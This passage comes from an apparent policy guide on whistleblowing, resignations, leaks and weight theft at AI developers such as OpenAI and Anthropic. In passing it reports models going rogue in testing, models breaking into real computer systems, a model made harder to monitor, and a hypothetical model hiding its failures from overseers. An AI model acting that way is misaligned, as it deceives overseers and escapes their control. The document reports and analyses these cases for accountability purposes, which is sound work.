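2. If one is likely, the auditor informs management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.
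3. The auditor reports its conclusions directly to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and the auditor expects this to justify resigning or departing from its standard report.
4. The company must notify the SEC within one business day and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor must give the SEC its own report within one more business day, even if it resigns.

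If the auditor reports to the board on a Monday, the SEC should hear by Wednesday. The law protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they say in these reports. However, an auditor may spend weeks investigating and waiting for management to respond before the third step.

Lawyers who represent such companies before the SEC must report evidence of a material violation of securities law, or a similar breach, to the company's chief legal officer. If they don't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, they must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. They can skip the chief legal officer if reporting there would be futile. SEC rules allow but do not require them to tell the SEC in some cases, for example to prevent a violation likely to cause investors substantial financial injury.

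Neither duty covers a danger that involves no illegal act. Lawyers' confidentiality rules vary by state. California lets a lawyer reveal a client's secret to prevent death or serious injury only if a criminal act would cause it. A company lawyer there who learns that a lawful release could kill people can press the directors to stop it, but generally can't warn the public.

### Which parts would work for AI

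The most useful feature of Section 10A is that it specifies when an auditor must tell the authorities and by what deadline, so the auditor doesn't have to weigh that duty against loyalty to a client. An AI rule could give a developer's board one business day to notify a named authority of an evaluator's grave warning, and require the evaluator to do so if the board did not. It could also shield the evaluator from lawsuits over an honest report.

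The trigger for such a duty would be much harder to define. Auditors check a company's accounts against standards that the company did not write, but AI evaluators have few such standards. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that California's and New York's laws require developers to follow their own plans but set no minimum standard for them. An evaluator could therefore confirm that a company had fully followed a weak plan. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has said that inconsistent methods also make evaluators' results hard to compare. Until standards improve, facts that are easier to establish could trigger the duty, such as a skipped test or a public claim that contradicts the evaluator's results.

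Developers often choose their evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but a listed company must have an auditor, and a public board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. A listed company that changes auditors must announce it within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements with the former auditor, who must state publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI evaluators would cost little and would not require agreed technical standards. Outsiders would learn far more from an evaluator's withdrawal, because the evaluator could explain it without relying on its contract for permission.

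Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic also aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Public funding would remove one source of pressure, but evaluators would still depend on the developer for access. If evaluators had a duty to report, a developer might respond by showing them less, so such a duty would work best alongside a legal right to see the relevant records.

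### Which laws protect evaluators and unpaid testers

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people from their own employer. When an evaluator who works for METR reports Anthropic, the company with a motive to retaliate is not their employer. The table shows whether the main laws, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act now before Congress, would protect three kinds of tester who report a developer.

| Law or bill | Individual contractor hired by the developer | Employee of an evaluation organisation | Unpaid individual tester |
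|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53 and section 1102.5) | No | Not from the developer; section 1102.5 may protect them from their own employer | No |
| New York (section 740) | Often | Probably not, because it covers reports about one's own employer | Probably not |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Yes, if the organisation is a contractor, subcontractor or supplier | Yes, for volunteers who learned of the breach through that work |
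| Britain (Public Interest Disclosure Act) | Sometimes | Mainly from their own employer | Usually not |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes | Not from the developer | Unclear |

Gitau and colleagues consider the gap in the bill serious because evaluators are well placed to notice when a developer has reported their results selectively or designed a test to understate what a model can do. They propose protecting anyone who has a written agreement with a developer giving them access to a non-public AI system or related safety information. This would cover unpaid partners as well as paid contractors. It might also cover business customers who try out an unreleased product, so Congress may want a narrower definition.

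There are precedents for extending whistleblower protection to contractors' employees. Federal law protects the staff of government contractors and subcontractors, and the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for people who report fraud extends to employees of a public company's contractors. An evaluator who reports that a publicly traded developer has misled its investors may therefore have a claim against their own employer if it punishes them to please the client.

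A developer that retaliates against an outside evaluator is more likely to cut off its access than to get anyone dismissed. The EU directive partly addresses this by treating the early cancellation of a contract for goods or services as retaliation and by protecting organisations connected with the person who reported. If a developer doesn't invite an evaluator back for the next model, it would be much harder to prove that a report was the reason. Unpaid testers who use only a public product can lose access even more easily, since the developer can usually close their accounts under its terms of service. Employees who want to help an evaluator should first check what they may share, because OpenAI has dismissed staff over sharing information with an outside group.

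## Resigning and speaking out afterwards

An employee who wants to stop supporting a developer's work may have to resign, whereas an outside evaluator can refuse to endorse a model and still keep their job. An employee can resign without anyone's approval, but what the public learns from the resignation depends on what the employee says when they leave and in the following months.

### Three ways to leave

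An employee who resigns quietly stops contributing to the work and tells outsiders almost nothing. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 without publicly criticising it, although he had helped to remove Altman six months earlier.

Employees who give reasons for resigning usually publish them within days, as an essay or a social media thread. They have the largest audience then, because their knowledge is fresh and their departure is news, but they have also had the least time to get legal advice.

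Others start campaigning later. William Saunders, a safety researcher, resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why. That June he and twelve others signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), an open letter asking AI companies to let staff speak about risks. Few people seem to plan this far ahead. Huxiu's *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (2026), a Chinese article on the departures, quotes one researcher whose first three steps were not wanting to take part, resigning and, roughly, telling everyone, and who had no idea what the fourth would be.

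### What a former employee still has to keep secret

A confidentiality agreement normally outlasts the job, and trade-secret law applies even without one. A former employee who has not signed a non-disparagement agreement may still criticise the company and discuss anything already public.

Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information. Trade secrets are details of how a system works that would help a competitor copy it. Confidential information is anything about the company that isn't public, which also includes internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. The distinction helps in deciding what would be harmful to reveal, but a typical contract covers both kinds of information. A former employee can therefore break the contract by describing a meeting from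 memory, even if they reveal no trade secrets.

Suppose the engineer with the empty test record resigns. They may publish their opinion that the company is careless about testing, but the company could sue if they publish the fact that the record had no result on 3 March. They could still give that fact in confidence to California's Attorney General. Reporting it before resigning is safer, because the engineer can still look up dates and names, and because some laws that protect employees don't clearly protect former employees.

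### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways members or customers can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or complain to try to change it (voice). One of his main examples was the Nigerian state railway. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain. The state covered the railway's losses, and the service did not improve. An AI developer that can easily replace its most worried researchers may likewise fail to improve after they leave.

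Complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff helped get Altman reinstated by threatening to move to Microsoft, and they did not have to leave. Someone who has already resigned cannot make that threat. An employee who is hard to replace, or who has colleagues willing to join them, should therefore tell the company, before resigning, what would make them leave.

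Hirschman also noticed that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose mistakes affect everyone. A researcher who quits an AI company still has to live with what it builds. That is a reason to stay and argue, and it seems to grow stronger as the company gets worse. Hirschman warned that this reasoning can keep people in their posts for too long, as it did with American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. Their superiors got used to hearing their doubts and carried on. Similarly, according to Huxiu, some former AI employees said that leaders listened carefully, promised to change and then did nothing.

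### Reasons to stay

An employee who stays can argue about a release before it happens, do safety work that the company might otherwise leave undone, and see evidence that no outsider would. The engineer found the empty record only because they worked there. Some staff also believe that their company is more careful than its rivals, and that the world is therefore safer if they help it stay ahead. This reason is weaker, because employees of competing companies can all believe the same about their own.

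Employees can also speak out without resigning. Neel Nanda signed the 2024 letter under his own name while working at Google DeepMind. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Few companies could replace that many people, and the signers kept their access and their say in internal debates.

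### Reasons to leave

The complicity argument for resigning is stronger in some jobs than in others. A researcher who makes models more capable adds directly to the danger, if there is one. A tester who finds faults mostly reduces it, and might not be replaced after resigning. Someone who writes a company's safety reports is in a more awkward position, because the reports inform the public but can also make a hasty launch look careful.

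In a later essay on principles for people in the race to build AGI, Saunders argues for following principles that hold up in many different situations rather than simply picking the action that seems to have the best consequences, because people may be misinformed or influenced by their colleagues more than they realise. There were plausible arguments based on consequences for joining the Manhattan Project and for using its bombs on Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the project in 1944, is the best-known person to have acted on a principle of this kind.

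An employee who hasn't decided whether to resign can write down which event would make them do so, such as a second release without a promised test, and check the note when that event occurs. Without the note, each new compromise looks small next to the last one.

Leaving also makes it easier to speak, and because people give something up when they leave, their warnings are harder to dismiss as insincere. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth, which was good evidence that he meant what he said about OpenAI, but not evidence that he was right.

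### Jan Leike and the OpenAI departures of 2024

Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was supposed to find out how to control AI systems much more capable than people before anyone built them. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power. Leike resigned in May 2024 and explained his reasons in a Twitter thread. As Lawfare recounts, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get enough computing power for its research, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

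Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. But OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately. On 28 May it announced a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its directors, and said in the same announcement that it had begun training its next frontier model. VentureBeat described the committee as OpenAI's attempt to meet the concerns "on its own terms".

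The committee can now halt a release, so it matters more than it seemed to at the time. Still, reviewing releases does not address Leike's complaint about resources for research. He joined Anthropic later that month to continue similar work.

Fortune (2024) named ten researchers, including Leike and Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by late August. In October Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned after more than six years, and OpenAI disbanded the AGI readiness team. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that Brundage thought neither OpenAI nor the world was ready for AGI. The following January, Fortune (2025) reported the departure of Steven Adler, who called the race to AGI a risky gamble.

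### The departures of 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic left within days of each other in February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. According to Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026), he wrote in his letter that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. This warning conveys how worried he was but gives Anthropic nothing specific to answer. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI that week, wrote a narrower essay in The New York Times comparing OpenAI's course with Facebook's mistakes.

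The resignation that reached the most people was Jacob Coxon's, on 8 September. Coxon, 27, had joined OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in May, working on the first and largest stage of training models. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan reports that Coxon believed OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had absorbed it but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Huxiu reports that he later told New York Magazine the next models to be trained might really frighten him. He feared that AI research would start to escape human direction.

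Anthropic answered that it had always been open about the risks and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, but it didn't address the charge that it was racing. Two colleagues who still worked there went much further. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. He soon added that, according to Anthropic's risk report, present models had little chance of gaining such power. *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN report published by KSL, notes that Coxon's post gained attention after Hubinger's reply. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that concern was greater among more senior employees.

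Some people called the thread a marketing ploy. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reports that the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised at "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job". But by Huxiu's dates, Coxon had been at Anthropic for about four months, after nearly three years at OpenAI, so he was well placed to describe what model builders expected and what they said to each other. Hubinger's agreement is better evidence of whether Anthropic's safety plans would work than Coxon's own opinion is.

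David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches before quitting, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that this approach becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. As an example, he cited OpenAI's failure to stop its models from going rogue during testing. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but said the company was not taking enough care as it sprinted between launches.

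Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster by itself (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He did not think new rules would be enough, and told Simon (2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*) that the culture itself was broken. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). These measures address his example better than his main complaint, which was about pace.

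### The four principles of the Right to Warn letter

Many of these people could say little about what they had seen. The 2024 letter was an attempt to change that. Seven people signed it by name and six anonymously, and all but two of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI. Its argument was that companies know things about their systems that they need not tell the public, that ordinary whistleblower laws concentrate on illegal acts, and that many AI risks were not yet regulated. It asked companies to accept four principles:

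1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. They will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will support open criticism and let current and former staff raise risks publicly, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
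4. They will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most controversial. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to report concerns to the public. A developer could reasonably object that the letter doesn't say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. An employee who has lost a fair argument might sincerely believe the process failed, but if the company decided, it could always claim the process was working. The EU's whistleblower directive avoids much of this problem by giving the authority a fixed deadline.

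Companies and legislators have met some of these demands since 2024.

| Principle | Company policy | Law |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism, and no threat to vested equity | OpenAI dropped the ban from its standard exit papers and promised not to cancel vested equity | American rules protect certain reports to officials but do not ban such agreements outright |
| Anonymous channels to the board, regulators and independent experts | OpenAI and Anthropic accept anonymous internal reports, but their published policies do not list former staff | SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, and the European AI Office takes anonymous reports |
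| Public criticism that protects trade secrets | Some current staff criticise their employers openly, without a clear written right to do so | The EU directive protects public disclosure in limited cases |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | No major developer is known to have promised this | The EU directive protects it under conditions, British law sometimes does, and SB 53 does not explicitly do so |

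The first principle has advanced furthest at OpenAI, where the public could see what the old agreements said. Progress on the third principle is easier to lose. Hubinger and Marks could write frankly in September 2026, but a junior employee can't know whether the company would tolerate the same words from someone less senior.

### Do repeated departures warn the public or remove dissenters?

OpenAI disbanded two safety teams after their leaders left, so anyone who stayed and shared their worries had fewer allies. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed in June 2024 that most employees seemed content and that jobs there were still highly sought after. This fits Hirschman's example of a railway that lost its most vocal customers but felt little pressure to improve. But it doesn't follow that Jan Leike, who co-led one of the teams, should have stayed, since by his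 account the team was already losing the argument over computing power.

Employees who resign can regain some of their lost influence elsewhere. Some have set up organisations such as AVERI, which works on independent audits of AI developers. Others join a competitor they trust more. People who had left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic, which is now one of the two companies that Coxon accused of racing.

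The resignations have varied widely in their effect as warnings. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Employees who left earlier had given much the same warning but reached far fewer people. Models from both companies had broken into real computer systems that summer, which made the danger easier to imagine, and senior people inside Anthropic confirmed what Coxon had written. A resignation seems to work best as a warning when some of the people who stay are willing to back it up.

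It is harder to show that resignations changed what companies or governments did. The best-supported case is OpenAI's retreat on its exit agreements in 2024, which came within days of Vox publishing them. But the published documents and the threat they revealed were the main causes, and Kokotajlo's resignation mattered because he had refused to sign his exit agreement. The Safety and Security Committee is a plausible second case. OpenAI announced it less than two weeks after Leike's thread, but the company was also dealing with the exit agreements and a dispute over a ChatGPT voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's.

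After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already called for AI regulation, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention that grew when the chief executives of AI companies called for a slowdown. Coxon may have made it easier for them to speak, but concern was already rising. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, had publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast.

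OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models in September and, in the week before Robinson's essay appeared, cancelled a model that had failed its safety tests. The essay can't have caused either step, although Robinson may have argued for greater care while he was still at the company.

### Writing a useful public statement

Leike's claim about computing power was useful because OpenAI had published a figure to compare it with. A journalist or a senator could ask how much of the promised 20% the team had received. Nobody can check a statement that a company has lost its way, and a spokesperson can answer it with a list of recent safety work.

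The writer should also explain the basis for each claim. Coxon could report what colleagues believed from his own experience, but his forecast of what AI would do by the end of the decade was an opinion, even if many experts share it. Figures need particular care. Nolan quotes Hubinger putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at "greater than 10 percent", while the CNN report gave his estimate as under 10%. A sentence saying what the number covers and how uncertain it is makes such mistakes easier to catch.

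A public statement should not include technical details that could help someone build a weapon, defeat a safeguard or steal a model. Such details rarely make the statement more convincing to general readers, and they give the company a good reason to discuss the leak instead of the danger. If only confidential details would prove the claim, the former employee should report them to an authority instead.

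Suppose the company's public safety report also leaves out the biological weapons test. After resigning, the engineer could write that the company promised in its framework to run this test before every release, that its published report gives no result, and that the company should say whether anyone ran the test. They could add that they worked on evaluations until April, did not see every team's results and cannot say whether the model is dangerous. A lawyer should read the draft first, since even a carefully worded question from a former insider can reveal something confidential. But anyone could check the public documents to confirm the omission, and the company could correct it by publishing the result.

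## Leaks, theft of model weights and sabotage

Unlike a former employee who points out a gap in a company's public documents, an insider who leaks confidential material has usually broken at least one promise, and American law rarely protects them from the consequences. These breaches vary greatly in how much harm they can do. An engineer who tells a reporter that executives approved a release without testing the model for biological weapons risks may embarrass the company, but one who copies the model lets whoever ends up with the copy run it.

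### Five acts, from least to most harmful

The table assumes an employee in California who acts without permission and outside any whistleblower protection.

| Act | Law the insider probably breaks | Harm to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a reporter about a decision | Contract; trade-secret law only if the account reveals something valuable to competitors | Usually small, though a mistaken account can ruin a colleague's reputation |
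| Passing internal documents to an outside safety group | Contract and often trade-secret law; computer-crime law if the insider had no right to open or take the files | Secrets or security details may spread if the group mishandles them or suffers a break-in |
| Publishing dangerous technical detail | Contract and often trade-secret law; other criminal laws if the insider means to help someone commit violence | Strangers may use it to build a weapon or defeat a safeguard, and nobody can recall it |
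| Taking model weights | Contract, trade-secret law and usually computer-crime law; economic espionage if the insider knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government | Anyone with a copy can run the model outside the developer's control |
| Damaging systems or training runs | Contract and computer-crime law | Safeguards may fail, and people may rely on a model whose faults nobody understands |

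A contract claim is usually the easiest for the company, because confidentiality agreements cover so much. The company can dismiss the employee, sue for damages and ask a court to forbid further disclosures. A reporter's promise to protect a source doesn't bind the employer.

Trade-secret law may not cover the bare fact that a test never took place. Where it does apply, the company can sue a recipient who knew that the material was leaked, so a safety group that accepts documents takes a legal risk of its own. Prosecutors must prove more for a criminal conviction, including that the defendant intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. A person who gives a reporter a memo without payment may not meet that standard, but someone who takes model weights to a rival almost certainly would, and could face up to ten years in prison.

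Stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents is economic espionage, which carries up to fifteen years in prison even if the thief has no commercial motive. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking files about the company's AI computing systems. Ding had no safety motive, but a good motive would not be a defence for an insider who knowingly gave model weights to a foreign state.

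Whether an insider has broken computer-crime law depends partly on what they were allowed to access. The US Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not break the main federal statute merely by misusing information they may lawfully access. California's statute is broader and can cover people who are allowed to use a system but take data from it without permission. Deliberate damage can carry a federal sentence of up to ten years for a first offence, and more if somebody is seriously hurt. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an administrator who had argued that a job maintaining a system gave permission to damage it.

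As with the engineer's memo about the missing test, whether a disclosure is legal can depend entirely on who receives it, and the EU's right of public disclosure protects even some reports to the press. Anyone who has already shared something they shouldn't have should talk to a lawyer before doing anything else. They should not delete messages or files, because destroying evidence can be a separate offence.

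### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI fired two researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo identified them in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. Their source did not make clear what either had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his side on a podcast that June, which Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He said he had written an internal memo warning that OpenAI needed better protection for its model weights and key methods, above all against Chinese espionage. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. He said that when the company later dismissed him, it told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning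 him again.

The alleged leak was a planning document that Aschenbrenner had sent to outside researchers about six months earlier. He said he had removed the confidential parts, and that the company objected only to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, which was already public. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation, and disliked his discussing AI policy with outsiders. The company offered him the equity he was about to earn, worth nearly $1 million, if he signed its exit papers, but he refused.

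OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated the security concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that they had not led to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the incident the newspaper described and informed the board before he joined. If this was the incident Aschenbrenner meant, the two sides disagree about the order of events as well as the reason for his departure.

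Nobody seems to dispute that Aschenbrenner raised security concerns and also shared a document outside the company. The only direct public evidence of which of these led OpenAI to fire him is his own account of what the company told him. Mowshowitz thought the leak was a pretext if this account was true and complete, but OpenAI has published neither the document nor its investigation's findings. Nobody has publicly explained what Izmailov allegedly leaked.

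A memo like Aschenbrenner's might now be a protected disclosure under SB 53, if weak security created a catastrophic danger and the writer was a covered employee, but a document sent to outside researchers still would not be. An insider who plans to take a serious concern to the board should therefore be especially careful about what they share elsewhere, because the company can cite even a harmless draft as a separate reason for firing them.

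### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were researchers who had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. In its first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI accused them of handling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct.

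The Journal reported that they allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, adds, citing Bloomberg, that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such details could help an attacker, so the company may have had a real security reason to act. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thought it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers and promised to demand an explanation.

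The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, sets out what each of them says the company told them:

- Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the evaluator it had asked to examine the break-in. He said the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
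- Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said it had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so.
- Balesni said he believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials.

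They also denied being the source of an article that The Information had published on 1 September about a new technique that might make OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. Eight days after the article, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI questions about the same technical changes and asked why it had deployed a model that it acknowledged would be harder to monitor. The article may not have prompted the questions, but they show that the subject mattered to the public.

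OpenAI answered the letter the next day. According to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and praised their willingness to challenge ideas. It told Forlini of clear policy violations but did not connect the dismissals to METR or the break-in, which conflicts with Korbak's account of his own case.

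OpenAI has not publicly named the outside organisation or said what information each person shared, who received it, or which rule each broke. Korbak's account points to METR, but the company may have meant another group, and Wang's account involves no outside group. Without these facts, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished dissent, enforced a reasonable rule, or did some of each.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who has argued for stronger whistleblower protection, withheld judgement on the dismissals but said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations. According to Nolan, he thought there probably shouldn't be one. But if Korbak shared only what his job required, his disclosures were authorised and he needed no whistleblower law to justify them. Staff who work with outside evaluators should get written instructions on what they may share, and ask again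 when a new subject comes up.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to give auditors less access. The work has continued, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR among four outside assessors. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Apollo Research, another of the four, may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) explains that if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined. There is no public evidence that the dismissals led to these limits.

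### The argument for some unauthorised disclosures

Philosophers who defend leaks have mostly written about governments. Candice Delmas's *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015) treats the unauthorised disclosure of state secrets as a kind of political vigilantism. The leaker takes over a decision that belongs to someone else, which is a wrong. Delmas argues that it can still be justified if the leaker acts within suitable limits and reveals something the public ought to know and debate.

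In one respect, this argument is stronger for an AI company. A government can claim that voters authorized it to keep secrets, but nobody outside an AI company chose its executives. Outsiders may still suffer if a model causes a disaster. They can't object to a danger they don't know about, and an employee and a company can't sign away outsiders' interest in knowing about it. But elected legislators wrote the trade-secret laws and decided which disclosures to protect, so someone who leaks to a newspaper overrides their decision as well as the company's.

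Ceva and Bocchiola argue that people who hold roles in an organisation owe one another an account of how they use the powers of those roles. When someone misuses a role, the others have a duty to help put it right. This duty gives an insider a reason to blow the whistle that does not depend on heroism or on predicting a disaster. The argument also favours channels where somebody has to answer, so it supports a leak only if such channels are missing or have failed.

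Applied to AI developers, these arguments suggest that an unauthorised disclosure needs to meet at least five conditions:

1. It concerns a grave danger or a serious deception about one, and the public could do something useful with the information.
2. The insider has tried the authorised routes, or has good evidence that they are closed or too slow.
3. The evidence would persuade an impartial expert, and colleagues with the same access have had a chance to find the mistake.
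4. The insider reveals only the facts needed to show the problem, and no hazardous detail.
5. The recipient can check the claim and handle the material responsibly, and the insider is prepared to justify the decision afterwards.

The engineer with the missing test result does not meet the second condition, because the Attorney General can act on a suspected breach of SB 53 and the law protects the report. The employee who has found a model hiding its failures has a better case. Suppose managers have dismissed the evidence, the board has not replied, no rule forbids the model's use, and no official has the power to intervene. The employee might then be justified in giving a careful reporter a two-sentence description of the behaviour, even though they could lose their job for it. Sharing the logs as well would tell the public little more and could teach others how to defeat the monitoring.

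Even if a leak is justified, there is still the question of whether the leaker should be punished. The Right to Warn letter asked companies not to punish last-resort leaks. Mowshowitz thought this was asking a lot and suggested a "duty to warn" instead. The rule against leaking would stay in force, and someone who faced an extreme danger would break it and accept the consequences, which others could later reduce. This would discourage frivolous leaks, but it would also deter people who are right but can't risk losing their salary or visa.

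### Mistakes, lost trust and tighter secrecy

The unilateralist's curse applies fully to leaks. Insiders can reduce the risk by asking colleagues to check the evidence and by choosing a recipient who will investigate before publishing. However, a journalist may be much better at verifying a story than at noticing that a technical detail is dangerous.

Mowshowitz quotes a different objection to the Right to Warn letter from Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI. Achiam accepted the need for whistleblower protection but thought the letter would let safety staff disclose anything they judged important, and that some of those disclosures could be "outright dangerous". He argued that staff at the leading developers had long been free to discuss catastrophic risks in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they did not share confidential information. They could lose that freedom if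 executives came to see every safety researcher as a possible leaker. Mowshowitz doubted that staff had ever been that free, since OpenAI's current employees did not speak in public as though confidentiality were their only restriction.

A company that fears leaks may also restrict who can see safety results. A researcher on another team might then never see the record showing that a test is missing, and so could not ask about it. Managers may put fewer warnings in writing. A leak that exposes one problem can therefore make the next one harder to find, and much of that burden falls on the leaker's colleagues.

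These are good reasons to make leaks rare, but they do not rule them out. Harsh or unexplained punishment can destroy the same trust. The three former OpenAI employees, who denied leaking anything, wrote in their October letter that talk about their dismissals had left current staff afraid to speak. A developer can encourage staff to keep its secrets by answering their concerns and explaining, as far as privacy allows, what a dismissed employee did wrong. And if a leak would probably prevent many deaths, that benefit outweighs the harm of the company's tighter secrecy afterwards. The objections matter most in the ordinary case, where the danger is uncertain and an authorised recipient is available.

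### Why the argument does not extend to stealing weights

The case for disclosure depends on the public learning something it needs to judge a decision. Model weights are billions of numbers, and a reader cannot learn from them whether executives ignored a test or lied about a result. A dated test report would be far better evidence. Taking the weights therefore fails the requirement to reveal only what is needed, even if the insider's fears are correct.

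Stealing a model's weights also spreads the danger that worries the insider. The developer can monitor and block users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model while no one else has a copy. It loses these controls over a stolen copy, and whoever has that copy can often retrain it to remove its refusals. If the insider believes that the model could help someone make a pathogen, the theft increases the number of people who might use it for that. Whoever obtains the copy may also join the race that the insider wanted to slow down.

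Giving the weights only to a trusted government or safety group for testing would still create a new target for intelligence services, and the recipient would have to protect them at least as well as the developer did. Officials also have safer ways to get evidence. The European AI Office can demand access to a model, and Nolan notes that California's Attorney General issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the time of the October dismissals. An insider can tell such officials which records to request without taking anything.

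Others may think that powerful models are safer in everyone's hands than in one company's. This is a serious argument for publishing weights, which some developers do. It does not justify one employee making that choice for the whole world, since nobody can reverse it if the employee is wrong. A theft also might not make the model available to everyone, because the first people to get it might keep it for themselves.

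### Why it does not extend to sabotage

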